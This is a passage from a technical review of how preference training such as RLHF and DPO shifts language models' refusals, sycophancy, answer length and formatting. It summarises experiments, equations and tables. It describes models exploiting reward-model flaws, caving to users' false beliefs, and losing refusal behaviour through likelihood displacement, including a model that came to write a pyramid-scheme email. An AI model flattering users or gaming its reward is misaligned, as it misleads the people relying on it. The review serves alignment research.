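All these figures assume that training reaches the optimum. With the 55 to 45 preference for compliance and InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the odds of compliance would rise about 23,000-fold and almost no refusals would remain. Training normally stops well short of the optimum. The model also uses the same parameters for every request, so it can't adjust its behaviour on each one independently.

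The calculation also assumes that the reward model exactly reproduces the raters' preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary reward model against a stronger "gold" reward model that stood in for human raters. The two agreed 75.9% of the time on answers in which every word choice was plausible given the ordinary model's training data. Agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance, on answers with at least one implausible choice. The language model wrote more answers of the second kind as training continued, so it increasingly learned from scores that were close to guesses. Such errors can push its behaviour in directions no rater preferred.

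SimPO needs a different calculation because it has no reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the core of SimPO from an objective that rewards varied output instead of closeness to a reference model. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ alone, so the model's original refusal rate would have no influence on the final one. In practice SimPO starts from an existing checkpoint and trains on a fixed dataset, which probably keeps it from moving that far. Çağatan and Akgün also used the objective to train models of three sizes on freshly generated summaries, running each configuration only once. At a learning rate suited to ordinary RLHF, models of all three sizes overoptimised, meaning that they exploited flaws in the reward model instead of writing better summaries.

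### How RLHF can amplify agreement

The same mathematics applies to sycophancy, which became widely known in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider requests in which the user expresses a false belief. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses that belief and 0 if it corrects it. From the tilt, they derive the change in the probability of agreement:

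$$P^*(A = 1) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A = 1) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(A(x,y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

The covariance is positive, and agreement increases, when agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. Under a strong KL penalty, this condition reduces to agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues next trace the reward gap back to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one show directly which kind raters prefer. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the model fits badly, the average and the gap can have opposite signs, so the theorem for that case requires the raters' bias to exceed a margin that depends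 on the error.

Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the rare bad answers lower its average log-odds of winning so much that the average is slightly negative, and so is its average reward relative to correction.

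To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or an objection to the model's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of prompts.

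Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In one experiment, increasing N raised sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and lowered it on the others, as the theory predicts. A PPO model was also more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned model it was trained from.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in this measurement. One instruction told the model to support the user and another told it to be accurate, so the two sets of answers may also differ in tone, confidence and length. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, reduces this problem by using a language model to make an answer vaguer, then to make the vague version more precise at roughly the same length. Comparing the two rewrites makes it easier to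 separate the effects of vagueness and length.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid A = 1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid A = 0]}\right\}$$

When rewards are constant within each group, $\lambda$ is the reward gap, so a 55 to 45 preference for agreement would need a penalty of about 0.20. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty gives the model closest to the normal RLHF optimum among those no more sycophantic than the reference. They also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts, because calculating one for each would be impractical. They did not train a model with either version. Both versions need a reliable way to detect agreement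 and to know when the user is wrong, and a model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Experiments on length and formatting

The first detailed evidence of this kind of growth concerned length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. They grouped answers by length and measured how much the reward improved within each group. They also trained models with a reward based only on length. The win rates compare the trained models with the SFT model, as judged by language models that may themselves favour long answers.

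| Dataset | Tokens per answer, SFT → PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (long answers to questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did nearly as well as a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons, but it did more than make answers longer. On WebGPT, answers from the model trained with it averaged 118 tokens, yet they did better than the longest of eight SFT answers, which averaged 141. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the model towards more descriptive text.

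The datasets leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the reward models rewarded length strongly. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Balancing the data for length removed this correlation but also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. Tripling the KL penalty cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but it didn't shorten the RLCD answers, and it lowered win rates on all three datasets.

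The tilt helps to explain why a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers to a request follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and each extra token adds $k$ to the reward. The tilt then raises the average length by $ks^2/\beta$. If raters choose an answer that is 50 tokens longer 52% of the time, $k$ is 0.0016. With $s = 50$, the average answer grows by 4 tokens at $\beta = 1$ and by 40 at $\beta = 0.1$.

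*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports similar growth in length under DPO. Preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data averaged 79.6 tokens, against 75.7 for rejected ones. The trained 2.8-billion-parameter model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer. Many were longer than almost anything in the dataset, so the model was extrapolating as well as copying. Subtracting a length penalty, $\alpha|y|$, from the reward kept answers much closer to the SFT model's length.

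Formatting can grow in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes reward models trained with small amounts of extra data favouring lists (1.4% of the baseline dataset) or bold text (0.7% or 1.4%). DPO on labels from these reward models increased the share of answers with lists or bold text. The share also rose when the reward model had none of the extra data, so removing the obviously biased examples doesn't solve the problem. The model already used lists and bold text often before DPO, so there were many formatted answers for a slight preference to reinforce.

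### Whether preference training is the source of sycophancy

The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them answered correctly, then challenged the answers in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

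In half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues reversed the labels. The prompts and answers were the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence that the direction of the preference caused the change.

Yet the preferred answers did not agree with users more often. About 6% of the answers on each side endorsed the user's stance, and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. The explanation seems to lie in which models wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. If one model writes all the winners and another all the losers, the reward that best fits the labels is

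$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_{\text{winner}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{loser}}(y \mid x)}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that model gives to the answer. This reward favours anything the first model does more than the second, including habits that the training conversations never show. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Six other preference methods, including SimPO, KTO and ORPO, raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. SFT on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect.

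Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training and came to a different conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers after SFT and after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
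| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user or avoids plain advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after SFT. The largest later rise, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came during RLVR, which doesn't use preferences. However, much of the SFT data came from other language models that had themselves been through preference training, so some of the sycophancy that a model picks up from SFT may have begun in that training.

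The two studies disagree most about OLMo 3's sycophancy when challenged, which rose by 20 points in one and by 3.3 in the other. Differences between their tests could contribute to this gap. Blank and colleagues mostly used short objections and asked for a bare answer. Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions, and their challenges escalated to include justifications and citations. The SFT model already gave in to those challenges about 60% of the time, so it had less room to get worse. For Tülu 3, both studies found that sycophancy fell after the official DPO stage. It more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced that stage's preference data with answers from the two Qwen models, so the effect of preference training depends heavily on the pairs used.

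Some of the wider disagreement comes from treating different behaviours as one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions. Every pretrained model shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user objected to a model's answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept their answer, while all the later checkpoints gave in more often. Models thus seem to learn to defer to suggestions during pretraining and to give in to objections during later stages.

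Human raters may contribute less to sycophancy than is usually assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than rejected ones, and often in cases where the user was right. The cases where the user was wrong could still matter. When arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In the Community Alignment data, the preferred answer was slightly more often the less agreeable one.

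The reward can also come from a language model following a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher with emphasis than with suppression. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result applies to badly specified rubrics, not to automated judging in general.

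### Whether a change in style costs accuracy or safety

The best evidence on length is that models can perform as well or better without much of the extra text. Park and colleagues found that DPO models with a length penalty and a small $\beta$ could match the length of ordinary DPO models with a large $\beta$, with win rates nearly 20% higher in dialogue and about 15% higher in summarisation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a modified DPO loss shortened answers by 10–40% and improved results, especially on reasoning. This suggests that rewarding length can reduce accuracy, though changing the loss may have affected more than length.

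A friendlier tone has a clearer link to errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer could reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. Those models were deliberately trained for warmth, so they may be much warmer than models trained on general preference data. A model that drops a correct answer because the user objects becomes less accurate by doing so, and the reversed-label experiment shows that preference training can cause this.

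The evidence on safety is much weaker. Singhal et al. and Park et al. compared answers by length, reward and win rate, but did not measure how the models handled harmful requests. Longer or friendlier answers may appear alongside fewer refusals simply because raters reward all three. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the style of the preferred answers, keep their treatment of harmful requests the same, and then measure refusals.

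## How training a model to refuse can make it refuse less

DPO can reduce refusals even when the data favour refusing, although the exponential tilt predicts fewer refusals only when the reward favours compliance. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on unsafe requests and marked the refusal as preferred whenever one answer refused and the other complied. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A drop in refusals after preference training therefore does not by itself show that the raters disliked refusals.

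Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable even as its lead over the rejected answer grows. By their definition, displacement has occurred if the loss has fallen and

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \ln \pi_{\mathrm{fin}}(y_w \mid x) \;<\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D} \ln \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y_w \mid x)$$

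where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{fin}}$ are the model before and after training, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any probability that the two answers in a pair lose must go to other answers. This displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as the same refusal in different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as compliance with a harmful request. The DPO loss can be identical in both cases, because it depends only on the two answers in each pair.

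### A three-token example

A language model picks each token in two steps. It first converts the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. It then takes the inner product of $h$ with a vector for each token $z$ in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding $W_z$. The result is the token's logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit:

$$\pi(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{\langle W_z,\, h\rangle}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\langle W_{z'},\, h\rangle}}$$

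Suppose there are only three tokens, with unembeddings No (−1, 1), Never (−2, 1) and Yes (2, 0), and $h$ is (2.14, 9.25). The logits are 7.11, 4.97 and 4.28, so the model answers No 85% of the time.

Suppose we now train the model to prefer No to Never. The log-probability of No minus that of Never is $\langle W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}},\, h\rangle$. Moving $h$ along $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which is (1, 0), increases this difference fastest.

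| Token | Before | Half a step | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Ratio of No to Never | 8.5 | 14 | 23 |

The training step makes Yes the most likely answer, even though No's lead over Never nearly triples. No was likely because of the second number in its unembedding, but Never has the same second number, so it cancels when Never's unembedding is subtracted from No's. The step therefore changes each token's logit by only the first number in its unembedding, which is −1 for No, −2 for Never and +2 for Yes.

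Displacement can also be benign with the same three tokens. If the rejected token is Yes, the direction becomes (−3, 1). A step of the same length lowers the probability of No from 0.85 to 0.77, but the probability of Never rises to 0.23 and that of Yes falls almost to zero.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single pair of one-token answers. The preferred token's log-probability is pushed down harder the larger this quantity is:

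$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large when the unembeddings of other likely tokens, such as Yes in the example, point in the direction of training.

The example moves only $h$ and keeps the unembeddings fixed, whereas real training changes both. Updating the unembeddings at the same rate as $h$ would make No more likely, because $h$ is a long vector and the upward push on No's logit grows with its squared length. Razin and colleagues also prove that if $h$ stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the preferred token never loses probability.

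That proof counts against the "squeezing effect", an earlier explanation by Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland. In their account, lowering a rejected token's probability moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. But their analysis kept the hidden embedding fixed, and in that case the upward push on the preferred token always keeps its probability from falling. Squeezing may still affect where probability goes, but it can't fully explain displacement.

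### Training on a single pair

To test whether this happens in real models, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model would make a certain statement. After SFT on one-word answers, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt and preference pair. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two points in training, averaged over several prompts.

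| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Contrary or hedging tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

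Many of these drops in probability were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability only when the two responses in a pair had similar meanings.

Those gains were also temporary. In OLMo-1B, Yes had gained 0.40 on average after five steps of training to prefer No over Never, but by step 25 lower-case "no" had the biggest gain, at 0.90. In Llama-3-8B, Maybe, No and Never were each among the top gainers in only one of five runs, and only early on. The experiment shows that training can briefly favour the opposite answer, even with one prompt and one-token answers, but not that the model ends up favouring it.

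### Longer answers and the CHES score

An answer of many tokens has a hidden embedding at every position, and displacement then also depends on how similar these embeddings are between the two answers. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer:

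$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the inner product of the preferred answer's sum with itself. If $H_w$ is (2, 1) and $H_l$ is (2, 2), the score is 6 − 5 = 1. If $H_l$ is (−1, 1) instead, the score is −1 − 5 = −6. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, so the theory predicts more displacement.

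The theorem behind the score treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly, and it describes only the immediate effect of a very small update. The score also simplifies the theorem, which gives every pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and replaced them all with 1.

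The simplified score still predicted displacement well. The researchers ranked the pairs in two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's scores, the more its preferred answers fell in probability, while in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers became more probable. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings.

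CHES has a bias related to length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so a longer rejected answer usually raises the score. Keeping only low-scoring pairs would therefore favour pairs with longer preferred answers, and could teach the model to write more. For filtering, Razin and colleagues use a version that replaces each sum with an average over the answer's tokens:

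$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \frac{H_w}{|y_w|}, \frac{H_l}{|y_l|}\Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \frac{H_w}{|y_w|}\Big\rVert^2$$

Neither version predicts which answers gain the lost probability. The unembeddings show this clearly for one-token answers, but Razin and colleagues found it difficult to say in general which long answers will gain it.

Other pairs in the dataset can make displacement worse, most clearly when the same answer is preferred for one prompt and rejected for another. This probably happens often in refusal data, because models tend to decline different requests in nearly the same words.

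### Training models to refuse

For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests. They removed 15 and trained on 85% of the rest, or about 370 requests. Two released assistants, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two answers to every request. A judge model decided which answers were refusals. A refusal always beat a non-refusal, and a reward model chose the winner when both or neither were refusals. Each assistant then trained on its own pairs for one pass of DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$.

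Both assistants already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Such a pair only ranks one refusal above another, as the token example ranks "No" above "Never", and contains no information about whether refusing is better than complying.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Mean change in log-probability of preferred answers |
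|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These refusal rates are for the training requests, and the rates for the held-out requests fell by similar amounts. One training request was for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct declined twice in similar words and offered other help both times, but after DPO it wrote the email.

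Choosing randomly between answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences don't explain the effect. IPO also reduced refusals. It is a DPO variant whose loss aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one.

Refusals also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs with two refusals. This is strong evidence for displacement, because every preferred answer was a refusal. Refusals fell after training only on pairs with two non-refusals too, but that result is less informative because the preferred answers all complied with unsafe requests, and training on them might reduce refusals even without displacement.

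The high learning rate may have enlarged the drop in refusals. Razin and colleagues tried five rates and used the highest at which training remained stable, which was 50 times the rate in their single-pair experiments.

### Filtering the pairs or adding an SFT term

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies. The first adds an SFT term, $-\lambda \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, to the loss, which directly pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. The second keeps only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third replaces the data with answers from various models, labelled by people, so that each pair has one refusal and one non-refusal.

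| Training | Change in log-probability, Gemma-2B-IT | Change in log-probability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger increase than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |

Filtering increased refusals more than the SFT term did, even though the preferred answers lost a lot of probability with filtering and gained some with the SFT term. The average probability of the preferred answers is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will refuse. A likely reason is that most of the pairs left after filtering have a refusal as the preferred answer and a complying answer as the rejected one. Training then makes compliance less likely, and the probability that the preferred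 refusal loses can go to other refusals, as it went to Never when Yes was the rejected token.

Because 5% of the data is only about 18 pairs, some of the benefit of filtering could come from training less. Training on 18 randomly chosen pairs would help separate the effect of less training from that of choosing the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more.

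Dropping pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals might work nearly as well as filtering by CHES score. These pairs tended to have the highest scores, and the judge model's labels already identify them, so a developer would not need to compute any embeddings. Results on the human-labelled data support this idea, although those runs also used a learning rate five times lower than the others.

The experiment is also narrow in scope, covering only two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and drawing both training and test requests from one benchmark. All the requests were unsafe, so the results don't show whether the models also became less likely to refuse harmless ones. The models wrote their answers once, before training, so training could not penalise any new kinds of compliance that emerged along the way. Razin and colleagues don't claim that the reversal always happens, and note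 that developers have used DPO successfully in many models.

### Later evidence on refusals

Many researchers have observed displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. But there is much less evidence that displacement can reverse refusal training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still illustrates the danger with an example from the original experiment, in which Gemma-2B-IT explains how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency.

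Refusal training has worked better when the preference pairs contrast refusal with compliance. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), models trained this way in Hausa refused every harmful test prompt before and after DPO, while the share of harmless prompts they refused fell to 11%. But the language got worse, and raters scored 94–95% of the refusals after DPO as low quality. The paper attributes this to DPO rewarding an answer for being better than the rejected one, which gives the model no incentive to write fluent Hausa.

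DPO had more modest success in two studies of attacks that trick models into misusing software tools. For *MCP Safety Training* (2025), researchers built 4,410 pairs that included a fixed refusal message preferred over the attacker's commands. By the strictest measure, even the best DPO model failed to refuse two-thirds of the attacks. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that DPO raised refusal rates, but never above 47%. These results fit the idea that clearly different answers prevent the reversal, but such pairs don't guarantee reliable refusals. A direct test would compare the same model trained on similar pairs and on clearly different ones.

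*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few unlikely tokens can make the whole answer improbable. The fall of 48 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's log-probabilities therefore doesn't mean that every part of its refusals became unlikely. *ComPO* (2025) replaces CHES with a similarity measure based on log-likelihood, which takes less compute, and reports less displacement and higher win rates in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

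Researchers also disagree about whether displacement is a fault. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that it is part of learning complex preferences. Preferred answers are often among the most probable ones before training, and a model that learns to satisfy many criteria may spread its probability over a wider range of good answers. This plausibly explains benign displacement in general chat, but not why a model trained only to refuse would start complying.

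### SimPO and online training

Razin and colleagues extended their theory to losses that weight the two answers differently, including SimPO. In the theory, SimPO's division by length adds an upward push on the preferred answer's probability if that answer is the shorter of the two, and a downward push if it is longer. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so on typical data the division may often make displacement worse. However, the theory only predicts probabilities, and they tested refusals only with DPO and IPO.

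An experiment with a related loss shows that a model can lose abilities even when the preferred answers stay about as probable as before. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B with an SFT term and a length-normalised DPO loss, which, unlike SimPO, uses a reference model. The preferred answers' probability stayed roughly flat, and over 96% of the growth in their lead over the rejected answers came from the rejected answers becoming less probable.

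Accuracy fell by only 0.55 points on extracting details from text resembling financial filings, by 3.52 points on writing tool calls, and by 30 points on sorting queries into five categories, a task the preference data didn't cover. The pattern held across eight training runs, but Yuan didn't test refusals. Yuan also didn't train a version without the SFT term, so the experiment can't show which part of the loss caused these drops.

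Generating fresh answers during training doesn't remove displacement either. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO on maths problems, with rewards for correct answers instead of preferences. They updated small models once on one problem at a time and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. For some problems it barely rose, and for others it fell. Gains tended to be smallest when the answers graded incorrect were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. In their theory, the cause is again similar hidden embeddings.

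Penalising wrong answers was still useful overall. When Deng and colleagues removed the penalty, the correct answers gained more probability, but average performance fell by 1.3%. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most lowered the probability of correct answers worked better. They also object to filtering out problematic examples, because it wastes data and misses cases where the correct answer gains too little.

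Displacement can be more severe when a model uses tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes GRPO training with a search tool. The probability of correct answers fell sharply after about 120 steps, and training then collapsed.

These online experiments measured correct answers, not refusals. Online training has a safeguard that a fixed set of pairs lacks, because the reward is applied to the model's new answers. If the model starts to comply with harmful requests, the reward can penalise that compliance. This makes a reversal like the one on SORRY-Bench less likely, but only if the reward model reliably scores harmful compliance below refusal. The reward model trained on arena votes, which favoured unsafe answers, would not meet that condition.

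## Controlled experiments on preference data and algorithms

Studies of votes and of likelihood displacement both suggest that the effect of preference training on refusals depends heavily on the pairs of responses used. Researchers can check this directly by training copies of one model on different datasets with the same method, then giving every copy the same tests, as Ivison and colleagues did with fourteen datasets.

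### One model and fourteen datasets

Each copy started from the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B and was trained with DPO on a single dataset. Some datasets came from web forums, some from human raters and some from language models acting as raters. The table shows the starting model and the results for four of the datasets. The last of these, UltraFeedback, contains answers from many language models, scored by GPT-4.

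| Preference data | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 votes | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 votes | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

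Instruction following improved in all four runs, but safety fell sharply after training on the 2023 arena votes and even further, by 33.7 points, after the 2024 votes. UltraFeedback improved instruction following more than either set of votes did and didn't reduce safety, so a model can follow instructions better without becoming less safe, at least on these tests.

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The other ten runs all left safety within three points of where it started, and two of them used half a million forum comparisons each, far more than the arena sets contain. Each result comes from a single training run, which matters for changes of a point or two but hardly for a drop of 24 points.

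The experiment can't show which feature of the arena data lowered the safety score, because the datasets differ in their prompts, in the models that wrote the answers and in who judged them. Voters' dislike of refusals is the obvious candidate, especially since Movva and colleagues changed a reward model's safety score by swapping only 1,000 labels. But the prompts may also contribute. When Ivison and colleagues trained only on the UltraFeedback prompts that came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the safety score was 87.5, a smaller drop of 4.3 points. GPT-4 had judged those answers, so human voters' preferences can't explain that drop.

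### What the fall in safety says about refusals

The safety score averages XSTest and ToxiGen. The XSTest result is an F1 score, which falls when a model answers harmful requests or declines harmless ones. In ToxiGen, the model is prompted to continue hateful passages about social groups, and a classifier counts the toxic continuations.

The paper doesn't break the safety score down by dataset, but it gives an XSTest score of 85.3 for the SFT model, which implies a ToxiGen score of about 98.3. These two scores are enough to calculate two extreme cases.

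| Preference data | ToxiGen score if only ToxiGen fell | XSTest score if only XSTest fell |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 98.3 | 85.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 votes | 49.3 | 36.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 votes | 30.9 | 17.9 |

In the first case, the model trained on 2023 votes would be responding with toxic text to about half of the hateful passages, and the one trained on 2024 votes to more than two-thirds. For an assistant, this is close to a refusal test, because the model has been asked to write something hateful and can pass by declining.

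In the second case, the fall more likely means that the model started answering harmful requests it used to decline, whichever test accounts for more of it. Over-refusal could in principle also cause the fall, but that would be a strange result of training on votes in which refusals usually lost.

The size of the drop in the refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests it came from. If most of the drop was on ToxiGen, the model became much more willing to write hateful text, but the result is little evidence of how it responds to other requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. Separate scores for ToxiGen, harmful XSTest requests and harmless XSTest requests would show where the drop occurred, without any new training.

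### PPO and DPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues also compared the two main algorithms on five of the datasets. They cut the larger datasets to about 61,000 pairs, so the DPO result for HH-RLHF differs slightly from the earlier one. The table shows only safety scores. StackExchange contains votes from question-and-answer sites, and Nectar contains answers ranked by GPT-4.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
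|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 votes | 67.3 | 79.4 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |
| Average | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 |

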